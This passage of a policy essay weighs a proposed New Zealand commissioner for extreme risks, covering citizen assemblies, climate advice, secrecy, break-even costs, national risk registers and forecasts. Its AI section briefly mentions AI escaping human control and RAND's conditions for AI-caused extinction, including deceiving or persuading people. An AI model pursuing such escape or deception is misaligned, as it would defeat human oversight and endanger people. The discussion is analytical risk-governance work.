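Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to make the remaining judgements. They would put proposals for reducing risk to deliberative assemblies, where citizens hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. They argue that humanity's future belongs to everyone, that diverse groups reach better answers, and that democracy restrains dangerous remedies.

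The third argument is the most relevant to an office whose job is to warn. Cremer and Kemp call the harm that a remedy may do "response risk". Congress passed the Patriot Act, with its wide powers of surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the nuclear threat led the United States to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. That correlation may partly reflect governments using more powers in disasters that were worse in ways the researchers didn't measure. Still, a commissioner who has to alarm ministers to get their attention should worry that they might respond with harmful measures.

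Boyd and Wilson, following Wiener, argue that specialists have to estimate the danger impartially and in numbers, because people can't learn from experience about events that have never happened. Cremer and Kemp reply that the public is not complacent. Surveys show little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and people often become more concerned after they have deliberated. But nuclear weapons and climate change are probably the two most publicised dangers in the world, so the surveys are weak evidence of how people would rank a volcanic winter.

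The argument from diversity is also weaker here than it looks. It relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically and in simulations that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group of individually better ones. Their model assumes that everyone recognises a better answer once somebody finds it. Nobody can recognise the better estimate of the annual probability of an engineered pandemic in this way, and a hundred people making varied guesses may all lack the same knowledge. A varied group is probably better at noticing a danger that the experts have overlooked, or a flaw in an evacuation plan.

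This suggests a division of labour. Experts would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. An assembly of perhaps a hundred residents, chosen by lot, would consider how much weight to give later generations, what level of risk is tolerable and which freedoms the government may restrict in an emergency. The commissioner would publish a ranking of the risks based on the assembly's weights, alongside another based on different weights. Ministers would then decide what to do.

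Boyd and Wilson suggest citizens' juries and *hui*, or Māori assemblies, to supplement a risk register. They also want the office to reach a consensus on acceptable risk with stakeholders, including future generations. Somebody living would have to speak for future generations, and choosing that person would be another political decision.

Whoever picks an assembly's expert witnesses and writes its questions has a lot of influence over its answers. Estimates of probability would still involve judgement when the evidence is thin. For example, Ord's estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence drew on a survey of machine learning researchers, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that such a survey can show whether the technology threatens humanity's existence. Members of Parliament may also resent an assembly as another outsider making moral judgements, which was one of the complaints about Israel's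 commissioner. But an assembly would at least give the commissioner a respectable answer when asked who chose the weights.

### What happens to independent advice

The commissioner could only advise. New Zealand law requires a minister to respond with a plan to risk assessments from the Climate Change Commission, an independent Crown entity. This arrangement is a recent test of how much difference a legal duty to respond to advice makes.

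In April 2026 the Climate Change Commission published an assessment of 37 risks, from failing water pipes to a loss of trust in democratic institutions. It rated how severe each risk is now and will be in 2050 and 2090, how well existing policies deal with it, and in most cases whether reducing it would help with others. Only one risk, to the stability of the financial system, had no significant gaps in policy. The commission gave policy on 12 risks the worst rating, "insufficient". It rated seven risks as already major, and three of those concern the government's ability to carry out adaptation, sustain it, and uphold the Treaty of Waitangi while doing so. The Minister of Climate Change has two years to produce a new national adaptation plan that addresses the most significant risks.

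Four months later, the Climate Change Commission's *Progress report* (2026) assessed how the government was carrying out the existing plan. It concluded that adaptation was not keeping pace with the risks and in some cases was falling further behind. The commission had identified the same gaps in 2024, including uncertainty about who would pay, no legal requirement for councils to plan, badly aligned laws and poor national data. This time it named the ministers responsible for each recommendation. Its advice on emissions had been no more effective. In July the commission warned that the country was at growing risk of missing almost every major climate target (Tukaki, 2026, *Climate Watchdog Warns New Zealand Drifting Off Course as Emissions Targets Slip*).

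Two years of specific public advice from an independent body had not closed the gaps, although the government had proposed a law requiring adaptation plans in priority areas and had paid to start developing a national flood map. Nobody can say how much of this it would have done without the commission. The commission was also assessing the response to its own advice, and a body that works on adaptation will rarely conclude that a government has done enough.

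Climate adaptation may be harder than preparing for extreme risks in one respect, because moving houses away from the coast is expensive and upsets residents, while an exercise or a written protocol for a solar storm costs very little. But floods and storms happen every year, and the insurer IAG estimates that natural hazards cost central government and insurers about NZ$4 billion annually. If losses on that scale don't produce action at the pace the commission wants, a commissioner warning about a one-in-a-thousand event will have an even weaker basis for urging it. The second consideration seems stronger, at least for expensive measures.

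Parliament could give the new commissioner a stronger right to an answer than existing officers have. At present the government has to respond only if a select committee takes up an officer's report and makes its own recommendations. A law could require the government to reply to each of the commissioner's recommendations within six months, with reasons, a responsible minister and a date. This would prevent ministers from staying silent, but they could still give vague answers, as the government did when it accepted 36 of the Covid-19 inquiries' 63 recommendations "in principle". Long deadlines also weaken the duty. The next adaptation plan is due in 2028, after an election, so the minister who received the assessment may not be the one who has to respond to it.

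Pairing the commissioner with a select committee would help only if the committee had time. In the Scottish Parliament's *SPCB Supported Bodies Landscape Review*, a 2025 study of the independent officials that parliament funds, the biometrics commissioner said he had submitted 11 reports in four years and given evidence to the justice committee twice. A Scottish minister called a commissioner "one voice among several" and suggested that governments feel pressure mostly through the media.

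A legal duty can force a government to explain itself but not to act, and few democrats would want an unelected official to have the power to compel action. Ministers' freedom to ignore advice is the most serious objection, because the office's value depends entirely on what others do with its work.

### What a later government can undo

New Zealand's Parliament can repeal most laws by a simple majority. It protects a few electoral rules by requiring the votes of three quarters of its members, or a referendum, to change them. A new risk office is unlikely to get protection that the existing officers of Parliament do not have.

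A minister's duty to respond to an assessment lasts only as long as the law that creates it, and the Climate Change Commission is again a useful comparison. ACT, a small party that joined the governing coalition in 2023, has revived its policy of abolishing the commission, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT policy to disestablish Climate Change Commission revived*. This is only a party policy and may not lead to repeal.

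Boyd and Wilson want the office to set up "commitment devices", which are arrangements that make it hard for a later government to reverse course. Besides guaranteed funding, they count openness as one, because "if a risk is broadcast, it must be addressed (or accepted)." This is too optimistic, since the climate commission published the same gaps twice. Publication is still harder to undo than a statute, because a government can repeal a reporting duty but can't withdraw an estimate that thousands of people have already downloaded.

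Physical preparations can also outlast a change of policy. Once a government has built diesel tanks or a backup communications link, a successor saves little by scrapping them. But medicines expire and fuel deteriorates, so a hostile or forgetful government can let a reserve run down by not replacing it. Programmes with grateful users are probably the safest. Hospitals and farmers' groups that rely on a fuel-rationing plan will complain if a minister tries to drop it. An office that spends its first years getting tanks filled and plans adopted may therefore have a more lasting effect than one that spends them improving its own statute.

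Committing future governments to a programme can also entrench mistakes. A commissioner appointed in 2028 will get some estimates badly wrong, and an arrangement that stops a careless government from abandoning a programme will also make it harder for a better-informed government to do so. Cremer and Kemp warn that temporary emergency measures tend to become permanent. It would be safer to protect the duty to assess and report, and leave the choice of programmes open.

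A sunset clause, which closes an office on a fixed date unless parliament renews it, goes too far the other way. Ian Elliott, a public administration lecturer at the University of Glasgow, asked the Scottish Parliament's review who would want to take on a body that might not exist after three or five years. New Zealand's criteria for officers require periodic reviews, which are a better compromise.

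### Overlap with other watchdogs

Scotland's review began because its parliament thought it was creating too many commissioners. In 2024 the Scottish Parliament's finance committee concluded that new ones could "no longer be the default response" to failures in public services or to calls for a champion of some cause. Scotland had seven such officials at the time of the review, and another five were planned or proposed, for patient safety, crime victims, disabled people, older people and future generations. These five would have added between £3.2 million and £4.9 million a year to a total budget of £16.6 million.

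The committee in charge of the Scottish Parliament's review thought that people sometimes saw a new commissioner as a "quick win" for the government, or as a way for an individual member to promote a cause, when the root of the problem needed attention instead. David Wilson, the clerk of New Zealand's House of Representatives, told the committee that people see an important new role and want to make it an officer of Parliament because that gives it "gravitas".

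The committee recommended a set of tests for any new office. The tests are not binding in New Zealand, but they are stricter about alternatives than the 1989 criteria. A commissioner for extreme risks would pass some of the tests but not others.

| Test | Likely result for a commissioner for extreme risks |
|---|---|
| Last resort: stronger powers for existing bodies would not be enough | Fails for now, because New Zealand has not tried a risk office under the Auditor-General |
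| Gap: no public body does the work | Passes for nuclear winter; weaker for pandemics and climate change |
| Permanence: the problem will not go away | Passes |
| Independence: the work requires distance from the government | Probably passes, though an independent Crown entity might be enough |
| Value: the office can show measurable results | Doubtful, because the events are so rare |

The review heard evidence on independence from the Scottish Fiscal Commission, which produces economic forecasts. The government pays for it, but a law forbids ministers to direct its work, and it refuses to share an office with civil servants. Its chief executive could not see "any significant advantages" in becoming a parliamentary body.

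Sarah Boyack's proposed commissioner for future generations was among the first proposals to fail under the new approach. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), the post was not a last resort, because witnesses had suggested other models, and it did not fill a gap, because its remit overlapped with those of existing bodies. The Scottish Parliament rejected the bill by 91 votes to 25. The process was a little unfair to Boyack, who had introduced her bill before the tests existed.

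One of the alternatives resembles Gluckman and Bardsley's plan for New Zealand. A paper for Carnegie UK and other charities compared six models and concluded that a commissioner would have the greatest impact but cost the most. It estimated that a stronger role for Audit Scotland, the public auditor, would cost £200,000 to £250,000 a year. Audit Scotland told the Scottish Parliament that these were not its figures, and that extra duties without extra money might dilute its existing audits. Boyd and Wilson have a similar worry about New Zealand's Auditor-General.

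In New Zealand the overlap would be greatest for the familiar dangers. The Auditor-General has examined pandemic planning, and the Climate Change Commission has assessed the emergency system, ports, electricity and banks. All of these would matter in a volcanic winter, but the commission considered only the effects of climate change on them. Parliament could bar the new office from work that others already do. Scotland's children's commissioner, for instance, may not investigate where that would duplicate another body's role. A similar rule would prevent most of the duplication, but it would not meet the last-resort test, and supporters of a commissioner still have to explain why New Zealand shouldn't try the cheaper option first.

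Small offices also have practical problems. Scotland's seven offices together spend more on audits than the parliamentary body that funds them does. Four of them share a building in Edinburgh, where the ombudsman's staff provide services such as personnel and finance to the other three. The post of patient safety commissioner took three attempts to fill. New Zealand, with about the same population as Scotland, would be looking for someone who understands eruptions, pathogens and artificial intelligence and can also get government departments to respond.

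### What should stay secret

Critics can also object that an office relying on publicity could help the people it is meant to guard against. Boyd and Wilson would remove sensitive details from a public risk register but publish the office's long-range reports unredacted, and for some risks the office could not do both.

A useful test for publishing an assessment is whether somebody could use it to cause a catastrophe or make one worse. Assessments of volcanoes and asteroids can be almost completely open, because an estimate of how much ash an eruption would produce doesn't help anyone cause one. An assessment of engineered pathogens could help an attacker if it describes which changes would make a virus more dangerous, or which border checks would miss it. Assessments of solar storms fall in between. The public should know that the power grid lacks spare transformers, but a list of the sites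 that could not be repaired would be useful to a saboteur.

The office should keep only the sensitive details of each assessment secret, rather than the whole risk. It could publish the nature of the danger, the range of probabilities, the likely harm, the agency responsible and the date of the last exercise. It would withhold locations, methods and anything another country had shared in confidence.

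Someone outside the executive has to check the closed part, since officials may be tempted to classify a failure as sensitive. Cremer and Kemp argue that nuclear secrecy in the United States weakened democratic control and may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading. The new commissioner would need security clearance and a right to see classified material, without the exception for secrecy laws that limits the environment commissioner. A small cross-party committee could receive the closed findings in private. The Officers of Parliament Committee already discusses budgets in private so that people can speak frankly. Secrecy is a manageable problem, though these arrangements would need careful drafting.

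### What New Zealand can affect

A sceptic might also say that New Zealand can do nothing about most extreme risks. It has no nuclear weapons to give up. Cremer and Kemp blame the most dangerous technologies mainly on powerful states, their military industries and very large technology companies, none of which New Zealand controls.

Boyd and Wilson answer the sceptic well on part of the office's work, since New Zealand can still watch for dangers that begin at home, stop others from growing once they arrive, and prepare to survive the rest. But the 2021 proposal would also have the office campaign for international cooperation and criticise other countries' reckless policies, and there the sceptic's objection has merit. A statement from Wellington is unlikely to change the course of a nuclear crisis, and the foreign ministry can make one without a commissioner's help. A small office would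 do better to leave most of this international work to others.

A more ambitious argument is that New Zealand should prepare to be a refuge from which humanity could recover. Boyd and Wilson think the country could use its better chances of survival to give humanity some protection. Most of the benefit would go to people not yet born, so the argument depends on how much they count, the same question that makes neutrality so difficult. The fuel, seeds and medicines a refuge needs are mostly the same ones that would keep today's New Zealanders alive, so a government can justify buying them without taking a position on how much future people count.

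### Whether the office would pay for itself

Suppose the new office cost NZ$5 million a year, about as much as the environment commissioner's. Take again the one-in-a-thousand catastrophe that would cost NZ$400 billion, an expected annual loss of NZ$400 million. The office covers its own cost if it reduces that loss by

NZ$5 million ÷ NZ$400 million = 1.25%.

This target may be harder to meet than it sounds, because the calculation leaves out several things, including possible growth in the office's budget. The Scottish Parliament's review lists the original cost estimates for its officials next to their 2025–26 budget bids. The ombudsman's office was expected to cost £990,000 a year and now asks for £7.9 million, and the information commissioner's has gone from £700,000 to almost £2.6 million. Two decades of inflation and some extra duties explain part of the increase, but probably not all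 of it.

More importantly, a report does not reduce any risk until somebody spends money on its recommendations. Suppose the commissioner recommends a programme that costs NZ$20 million a year, and has a one-in-ten chance of persuading a government that would otherwise have done nothing. If the programme removes a share *r* of the expected loss, the office breaks even when

0.1 × (*r* × NZ$400 million − NZ$20 million) = NZ$5 million,

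so *r* has to be 17.5%. That is fourteen times the original target, and it comes only from admitting that the programme costs money and that ministers usually say no.

The expected loss is little more than a guess. If the true probability were ten times lower or higher, the simple target would change as follows.

| Annual probability | Expected annual loss | Reduction needed to cover NZ$5 million |
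|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | NZ$40 million | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | NZ$400 million | 1.25% |
| 1% | NZ$4 billion | 0.125% |

Nobody could observe whether the office had reached its target. Reducing a probability of 0.1% a year by 1.25% means one catastrophe every 1,013 years on average, rather than one every 1,000. If the office instead reduced the damage by 1.25%, the cost of a catastrophe would fall from NZ$400 billion to NZ$395 billion, a difference far smaller than the error in any estimate of the total.

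Adding the value of future generations to the sum would make the expected loss enormous and the required reduction tiny. Cremer and Kemp illustrate the problem with this reasoning through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that Pascal would maximise expected value by handing over the wallet. In the same way, if the loss is large enough, even an office with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing any good will appear to pay for itself, and so will every rival use of the money. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should pass some threshold of plausibility before resources are spent on it. They also observe that expected value is least reliable when people know little about the probabilities, as is usually the case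 with extreme risks.

The break-even calculation is still useful for rejecting proposals that cost too much. On the middle estimate, an office that cost NZ$500 million a year could not be worth the money even if it eliminated the risk. At NZ$5 million, the cost is too small to be a good reason for refusing, but the calculation gives no reason to expect a benefit. The calculation also compares the office only with doing nothing, when the alternatives include giving the same NZ$5 million to the Auditor-General or spending it on diesel storage.

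Parliament would have to judge the office by what can be observed within a few years. For example, it could ask how many dangers that had no responsible agency were given one after the commissioner pointed them out, what share of the faults found in exercises had been fixed by departments a year later, and how many weeks the country's hospitals could run without imports. An auditor could check all three, and could use the departments' files to find out whether officials had acted because of the commissioner or had already planned to.

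## How national risk assessments count extreme risks, and why they leave them out

A commissioner would have to work with governments' existing estimates of probability and harm. These come from national risk assessments, in which officials score a country's dangers by a common method. Published risk registers are based on these assessments.

### How officials score a risk

Under the British method, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department responsible for each risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after discounting highly unlikely versions. The department estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two if it would be deliberate. It also scores the harm on seven scales, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services.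 Officials combine these scores into one impact score, ask outside experts to challenge the results, and plot each risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

Both scores run from 1 to 5. On the likelihood scale in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25%, and 5 means more than 25%. The score depends on the length of the time window, because an event with a 0.1% chance each year has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of happening at least once in *n* years.

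| Window | Chance of at least one event | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | just under 0.2% | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 2 |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 3 |

Britain uses the other two windows but not the fifty-year one. The deliberate release of an engineered pathogen would score 1, while a natural disaster with the same yearly probability would score 2. The government uses the shorter window for malicious risks because they can change quickly. That makes sense for a terrorist group whose plans may be different next year, but less sense for a technology that will still be dangerous in 2050.

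The 2020 British register covered risks only one year ahead, which Resilience First (2021) listed among the weaknesses that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had identified. A short window makes nuclear war look much less likely. The Strategist's *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar* cites expert estimates of about 1% a year, which is about 5% over five years but more than 50% by 2100.

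### Why the largest risks are missing

The choice of scenario probably leaves more of the danger out of an assessment than the choice of window does. In Switzerland, the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) outlines three intensities of each hazard, "significant", "major" and "extreme", but experts score only the major one. The major earthquake has a magnitude of about 6.5 and does damage up to 80 kilometres away, compared with about 7.0 and 120 kilometres for the extreme one. Using the same intensity throughout lets the office compare hazards, and it regards the extreme versions as "barely conceivable in Switzerland".

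Leaving out the extreme version can leave out most of the risk. Suppose a country faces a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10,000 people and a 0.1% yearly chance of one that kills a million. The expected deaths are

0.02 × 10,000 = 200 a year, and

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year.

An assessment that scores only the milder pandemic misses five sixths of the expected deaths.

Covid-19 suggests that real disasters can follow this pattern. In their own summary of a 2023 paper, Boyd and Wilson report that Covid-19 was already worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments, though it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. Even by the conservative official count, it caused about 95% of all disaster deaths this century.

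British assessors made a similar mistake in the 2017 register, which allowed for only 100 deaths from an emerging disease. Yet Britain and several Nordic countries had identified a pandemic as the most serious type of risk while the public was preoccupied with terrorism, as Lidén (2021) points out in *National Risk Assessments*. The figure of 100 deaths belonged to a separate entry for new diseases. Like the officials behind New Zealand's influenza plan, the British assessors had taken one kind of pandemic seriously and assumed that other diseases would be much milder.

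A danger that is on the matrix may still look smaller than it is, because the top impact category has no upper limit. Kevin Kohler compared European assessments in 2023 and found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had impact categories that reached roughly as high as Covid-19. Even in those countries, a pandemic ten times worse than Covid-19 would get the same score. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war would affect a country that took no part in it, and found the top categories seriously inadequate.

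Some risks are left out because of who does the assessing. The Swiss catalogue covers hazards that could realistically occur in Switzerland and fall within the remit of civil protection. British scores mainly measure harm within Britain, even when the event happens abroad. Most European assessments also exclude military risks, though Finland and the Netherlands include some. Lidén explains that governments usually classify their military assessments, military intelligence agencies focus on current threats, and the European Union's guidelines for national risk assessments came from its internal security policy, which does not cover defence. Past experience also affects which hazards are included. According to the Public Health Communication Centre, Britain added volcanoes to its register only after an Icelandic eruption in 2010.

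Boyd and Wilson examined five national assessments, and Kohler examined nine. They found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in them. Norway's assessment has one sentence on a large eruption that could "cool the earth by several degrees", but does not discuss the effects on the rest of the world. The European Commission's guidance, by contrast, recommends including a risk, however rare, if the likely damage exceeds 0.6% of national income, a threshold that a volcanic winter would easily exceed. Under the guidance, assessments should ideally also look at least 25 to 35 years ahead.

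International bodies have a different gap from most European registers, which leave nuclear war to the armed forces. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, searched the United Nations Digital Library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risk (69%) concerned nuclear war. Other dangers, such as artificial intelligence and supervolcanoes, appeared rarely, as did existential risk as a general category. The search shows which dangers diplomats describe as existential, but not how much work they do on each. For example, a thorough United Nations programme on volcanic ash might never use the word "existential".

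### How the ranking depends on the assumptions

In *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (*Risk Analysis*, 2023), Boyd and Wilson invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences and ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or fifty), the discount rate (0% or 3%) and the decision rule, which is the principle for turning estimates into priorities. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. Because the risks were invented, this shows that the ranking can change, but not how often it would in a real risk register.

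Discounting can have a large effect over fifty years. A loss fifty years away keeps about 37% of its value at a rate of 2% a year, and about 9% at 5%. But discounting alone cannot reorder two risks whose expected annual losses stay constant, since it reduces both totals by the same proportion. It matters when one danger is growing. Suppose floods have an expected annual loss of NZ$100 million every year. For an engineered pandemic, suppose the figure is NZ$5 million in the first year and rises by NZ$5 million each year as the technology spreads. The totals, in millions of New Zealand dollars, are:

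| Assumption | Floods | Engineered pandemic | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 100 | 5 | Floods |
| Fifty years, no discounting | 5,000 | 6,375 | Pandemic |
| Fifty years at 2% | 3,140 | 3,370 | Pandemic |
| Fifty years at 5% | 1,830 | 1,480 | Floods |

Every row uses the same estimates of the two dangers. A reader who saw only the final ranking could not tell whether floods ranked first because of hydrology or because of the Treasury's discount rate.

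The decision rule can matter even more. Ranking by expected deaths is one rule, and refusing to accept any risk above a fixed limit is another. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* takes its limit from British rules on nuclear waste. The radiation regulator wanted operators of a waste site to keep reducing the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million, though an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. Ten deaths at that probability is an expected toll of 0.00001 a year. To keep the expected toll from human extinction about as low, the yearly probability would have to be below

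0.00001 ÷ 8 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion.

The paper argues that a consistent policy would be even stricter. A regulator could apply such a limit to an experiment or a factory, which it can forbid, but the limit doesn't help with volcanic eruptions or other countries' nuclear weapons, which New Zealand cannot control.

The matrix also hides large differences in expected harm. *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*, a public brochure from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, says that a hazard's risk is greater the closer it lies to the top right. In Boyd and Wilson's example, risks B and D both lie in that corner, but D has 20 times as many expected deaths as B. Most British likelihood bands span a factor of five, so if each impact band spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same square can differ almost fiftyfold in expected harm. Boyd and Wilson would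 replace the matrix with a numerical ranking by expected harm, using an agreed scenario, period and discount rate.

They also made simple estimates for real existential risks, and found that the expected yearly harm from several of them exceeded that from all the usual natural hazards combined, even counting only people alive today. If that is right, a government can put these risks on its register without first settling the dispute over future generations. Critics of the paper would have to dispute its probabilities, which are easy to challenge.

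*Mapping Australia's Risk Landscape* (Graham et al., 2025) later applied the comparison between global catastrophic risks and traditional hazards to one country. In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) cite both this study and their own paper for the claim that the omitted risks may cause orders of magnitude more expected annual harm than conventional hazards. Boyd worked on both studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

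### Neighbours that disagree

*National risk assessments of cross-border risks* (2023), Kohler's report for CSS, a security studies centre in Zurich, compares how nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re assess electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. The countries have related risk profiles for these hazards, but there are notable differences in their estimates of both likelihood and impact, which suggests that the assessments don't measure something stable.

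The estimates also changed greatly within one country. In 2015 Switzerland put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80. In 2020 it put the chance of a storm of the same strength at 1 in 1,700, about 21 times lower, based on a new mathematical analysis of how the intensity of storms declines after an event. Boyd and Wilson mention later evidence from radioactive carbon in tree rings, which suggests that large storms may be more common than scientists had thought, so the next revision could raise the figure again.

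The volcanic estimates are further apart. Switzerland gave a chance of 1 in 70,000, and Britain between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. The two countries may have had quite different eruptions in mind, so it would be wrong to treat the whole difference as error. However, neither assessment mentioned an eruption elsewhere on the scale of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 cooled the climate, for which Boyd and Wilson give a yearly chance of 1 in 625. Over a century that comes to

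1 − (624 ÷ 625)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 15%,

close to the one-in-six chance this century of an eruption with significant global effects given by the volcanologists Cassidy and Mani, in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*. The rarest eruptions are more disputed. In a reply to *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, a critic agreed that eruptions alone were extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but objected to deriving a single probability from one new climate-modelling paper. Another paper, the critic thought, would have given a completely different picture.

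These disagreements weaken the argument that extreme risks should be left out because their probabilities are too uncertain. Governments already publish estimates for solar storms that are uncertain by a factor of twenty, so the same degree of uncertainty should be acceptable for a volcanic winter.

### The case against the numbers

One could also conclude that governments should trust all these numbers less. In 2012 Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty studied the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments. According to Lidén, they objected that governments presented the assessments as objective while glossing over the political decisions, limited information and scientific uncertainty behind them. They thought this encouraged paternalism, with experts deciding what the public needed protection from.

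The Swiss calculations contain a good example of such a decision. The Federal Office for Civil Protection converts deaths into money so that it can add them to other damage, and in its latest assessment it raised the cost of a death from 6.2 million to 7.4 million Swiss francs. A disaster that kills 1,000 people now counts for 1.2 billion francs more than before, though the hazard is the same. The office publishes the change and its reasons, which partly answers the criticism, but few people who look at the final diagram will know about it.

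Lidén (2022), in *A better foundation for national security?*, found the risk assessments of the five Nordic countries convincing as correctives to what politicians and the public believe about risk, but not reliable or representative enough to set the priorities of national security policy as a whole. Research on extreme risks is also geographically unrepresentative. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, estimate that authors in the United States and Britain produced about 65% of the literature, and authors in Africa about 1%.

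Very small probabilities have a further weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The true figure has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The chance that the calculation is mistaken and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case for this reasoning. It also applies to alarming estimates, because an argument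 that a catastrophe is likely can contain a mistake too, and allowing for that would usually lower the figure.

Some risk analysts think "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which uses expert judgements about ice sheets and rising seas, calls it a "fig leaf" for going back to unstructured discussion. The paper points out that analysts of nuclear accidents and volcanoes have always worked with too little data and unproven models, and have spent more than 50 years developing ways to question experts. Analysts can test experts on questions with known answers, then combine their judgements, giving more weight to those who did well.

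Structured questioning is clearly better than asking whoever is available, but it works best when the test questions resemble the real one. A geologist who accurately estimates last year's melting has shown skill relevant to forecasting next century's sea level. Relevant test questions are much harder to write for the chance that a new technology will end civilisation.

### What forecasters think, and the problem of AI

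The largest attempt to quantify extreme risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The participants tried to persuade one another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces the tournament's median estimates of total risk by 2100.

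| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The uncertainty ranges around the two groups' medians do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It is less clear which group to believe. Specialists know more about their subjects, but people who already think a danger is grave are more likely to make a career of studying it. In the tournament, specialists' levels of concern about different catastrophes were also strongly correlated, which suggests that a general outlook, as well as technical knowledge, influenced their answers. Superforecasters have better records on short-term questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

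A government might not need to choose between them to decide whether the subject belongs on its register. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, a 1% chance of extinction is about 0.013% a year, and a 6% chance about 0.08%. For New Zealand's five million people this gives

5 million × 0.00013 ≈ 650 expected deaths a year, or

5 million × 0.0008 ≈ 4,000 expected deaths a year.

The Christchurch earthquake of February 2011 killed 185 people. Even on the superforecasters' estimate, extinction risk would rank high by expected deaths, though both groups' estimates could be wrong by much more than the difference between them.

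Artificial intelligence (AI) is the hardest of these risks to score. In the tournament, the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were about 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists. Both estimates predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On one of the tournament's shorter-term questions, superforecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Progress was faster than both groups had expected, which is a good reason not to treat the 2022 figures as current. It doesn't show that they underestimated the danger, because a system can be very good at mathematics without threatening anyone.

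Even with better forecasters, AI would be hard to place on a risk matrix. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency, and the technology can change a lot within a five-year window. AI may also contribute to other risks on the register, for example by helping someone to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, so officials could count the same deaths twice or not at all. Britain assesses AI as a "chronic" risk, using a separate method, and asks departments to consider how it could make sudden events worse. This is a sensible way to handle cyberattacks, but it leaves no obvious place for an AI system that escapes human control, which could itself be a sudden event.

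Researchers also mean different things by an AI catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, whereas Boyd and Wilson's threshold is about 800 million. So two people who agree completely about the future could still give very different probabilities of a catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani found that no definition in the field is settled or universally adopted.

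In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, assessed the risks from AI and five other hazards, including asteroids and nuclear war, over the next 30 years for the US government (RAND, 2024). In 2025 it published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which considered whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. RAND did not estimate a probability. It thought extinction would be extremely hard to cause by any of these means, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, but it could not rule it out. An AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running without them.

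RAND's list of conditions is arguably more useful to a government than a percentage. Officials can check whether AI controls important physical systems and restrict it if necessary, but nobody can observe a 3% chance of extinction. The *Dimensional Characterization* paper similarly traces the steps from the source of a danger to the harm, looks for measures that would interrupt them, and compares each risk with a historical precedent. Officials can use such methods. The Strategist's *AI's National-Security Risks Are Falling Through the Gaps* (2025) describes an Australian report that used the British risk assessment as a framework for five AI threats, including unauthorised behaviour by AI systems and access to biological weapons. However, describing how a disaster could happen does not show how likely it is, and a vivid description can make it seem more likely.

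### What a commissioner could publish

A commissioner could publish something useful without settling these disputes. For each risk, the office could describe the extreme version as well as the version that officials score. It could give the range of expert estimates, say why they differ, and show how the ranking changes with the time horizon and the discount rate. When an estimate changed as much as Switzerland's did for solar storms, the office would explain why. Most of this requires access to the government's working papers more than it requires new research.

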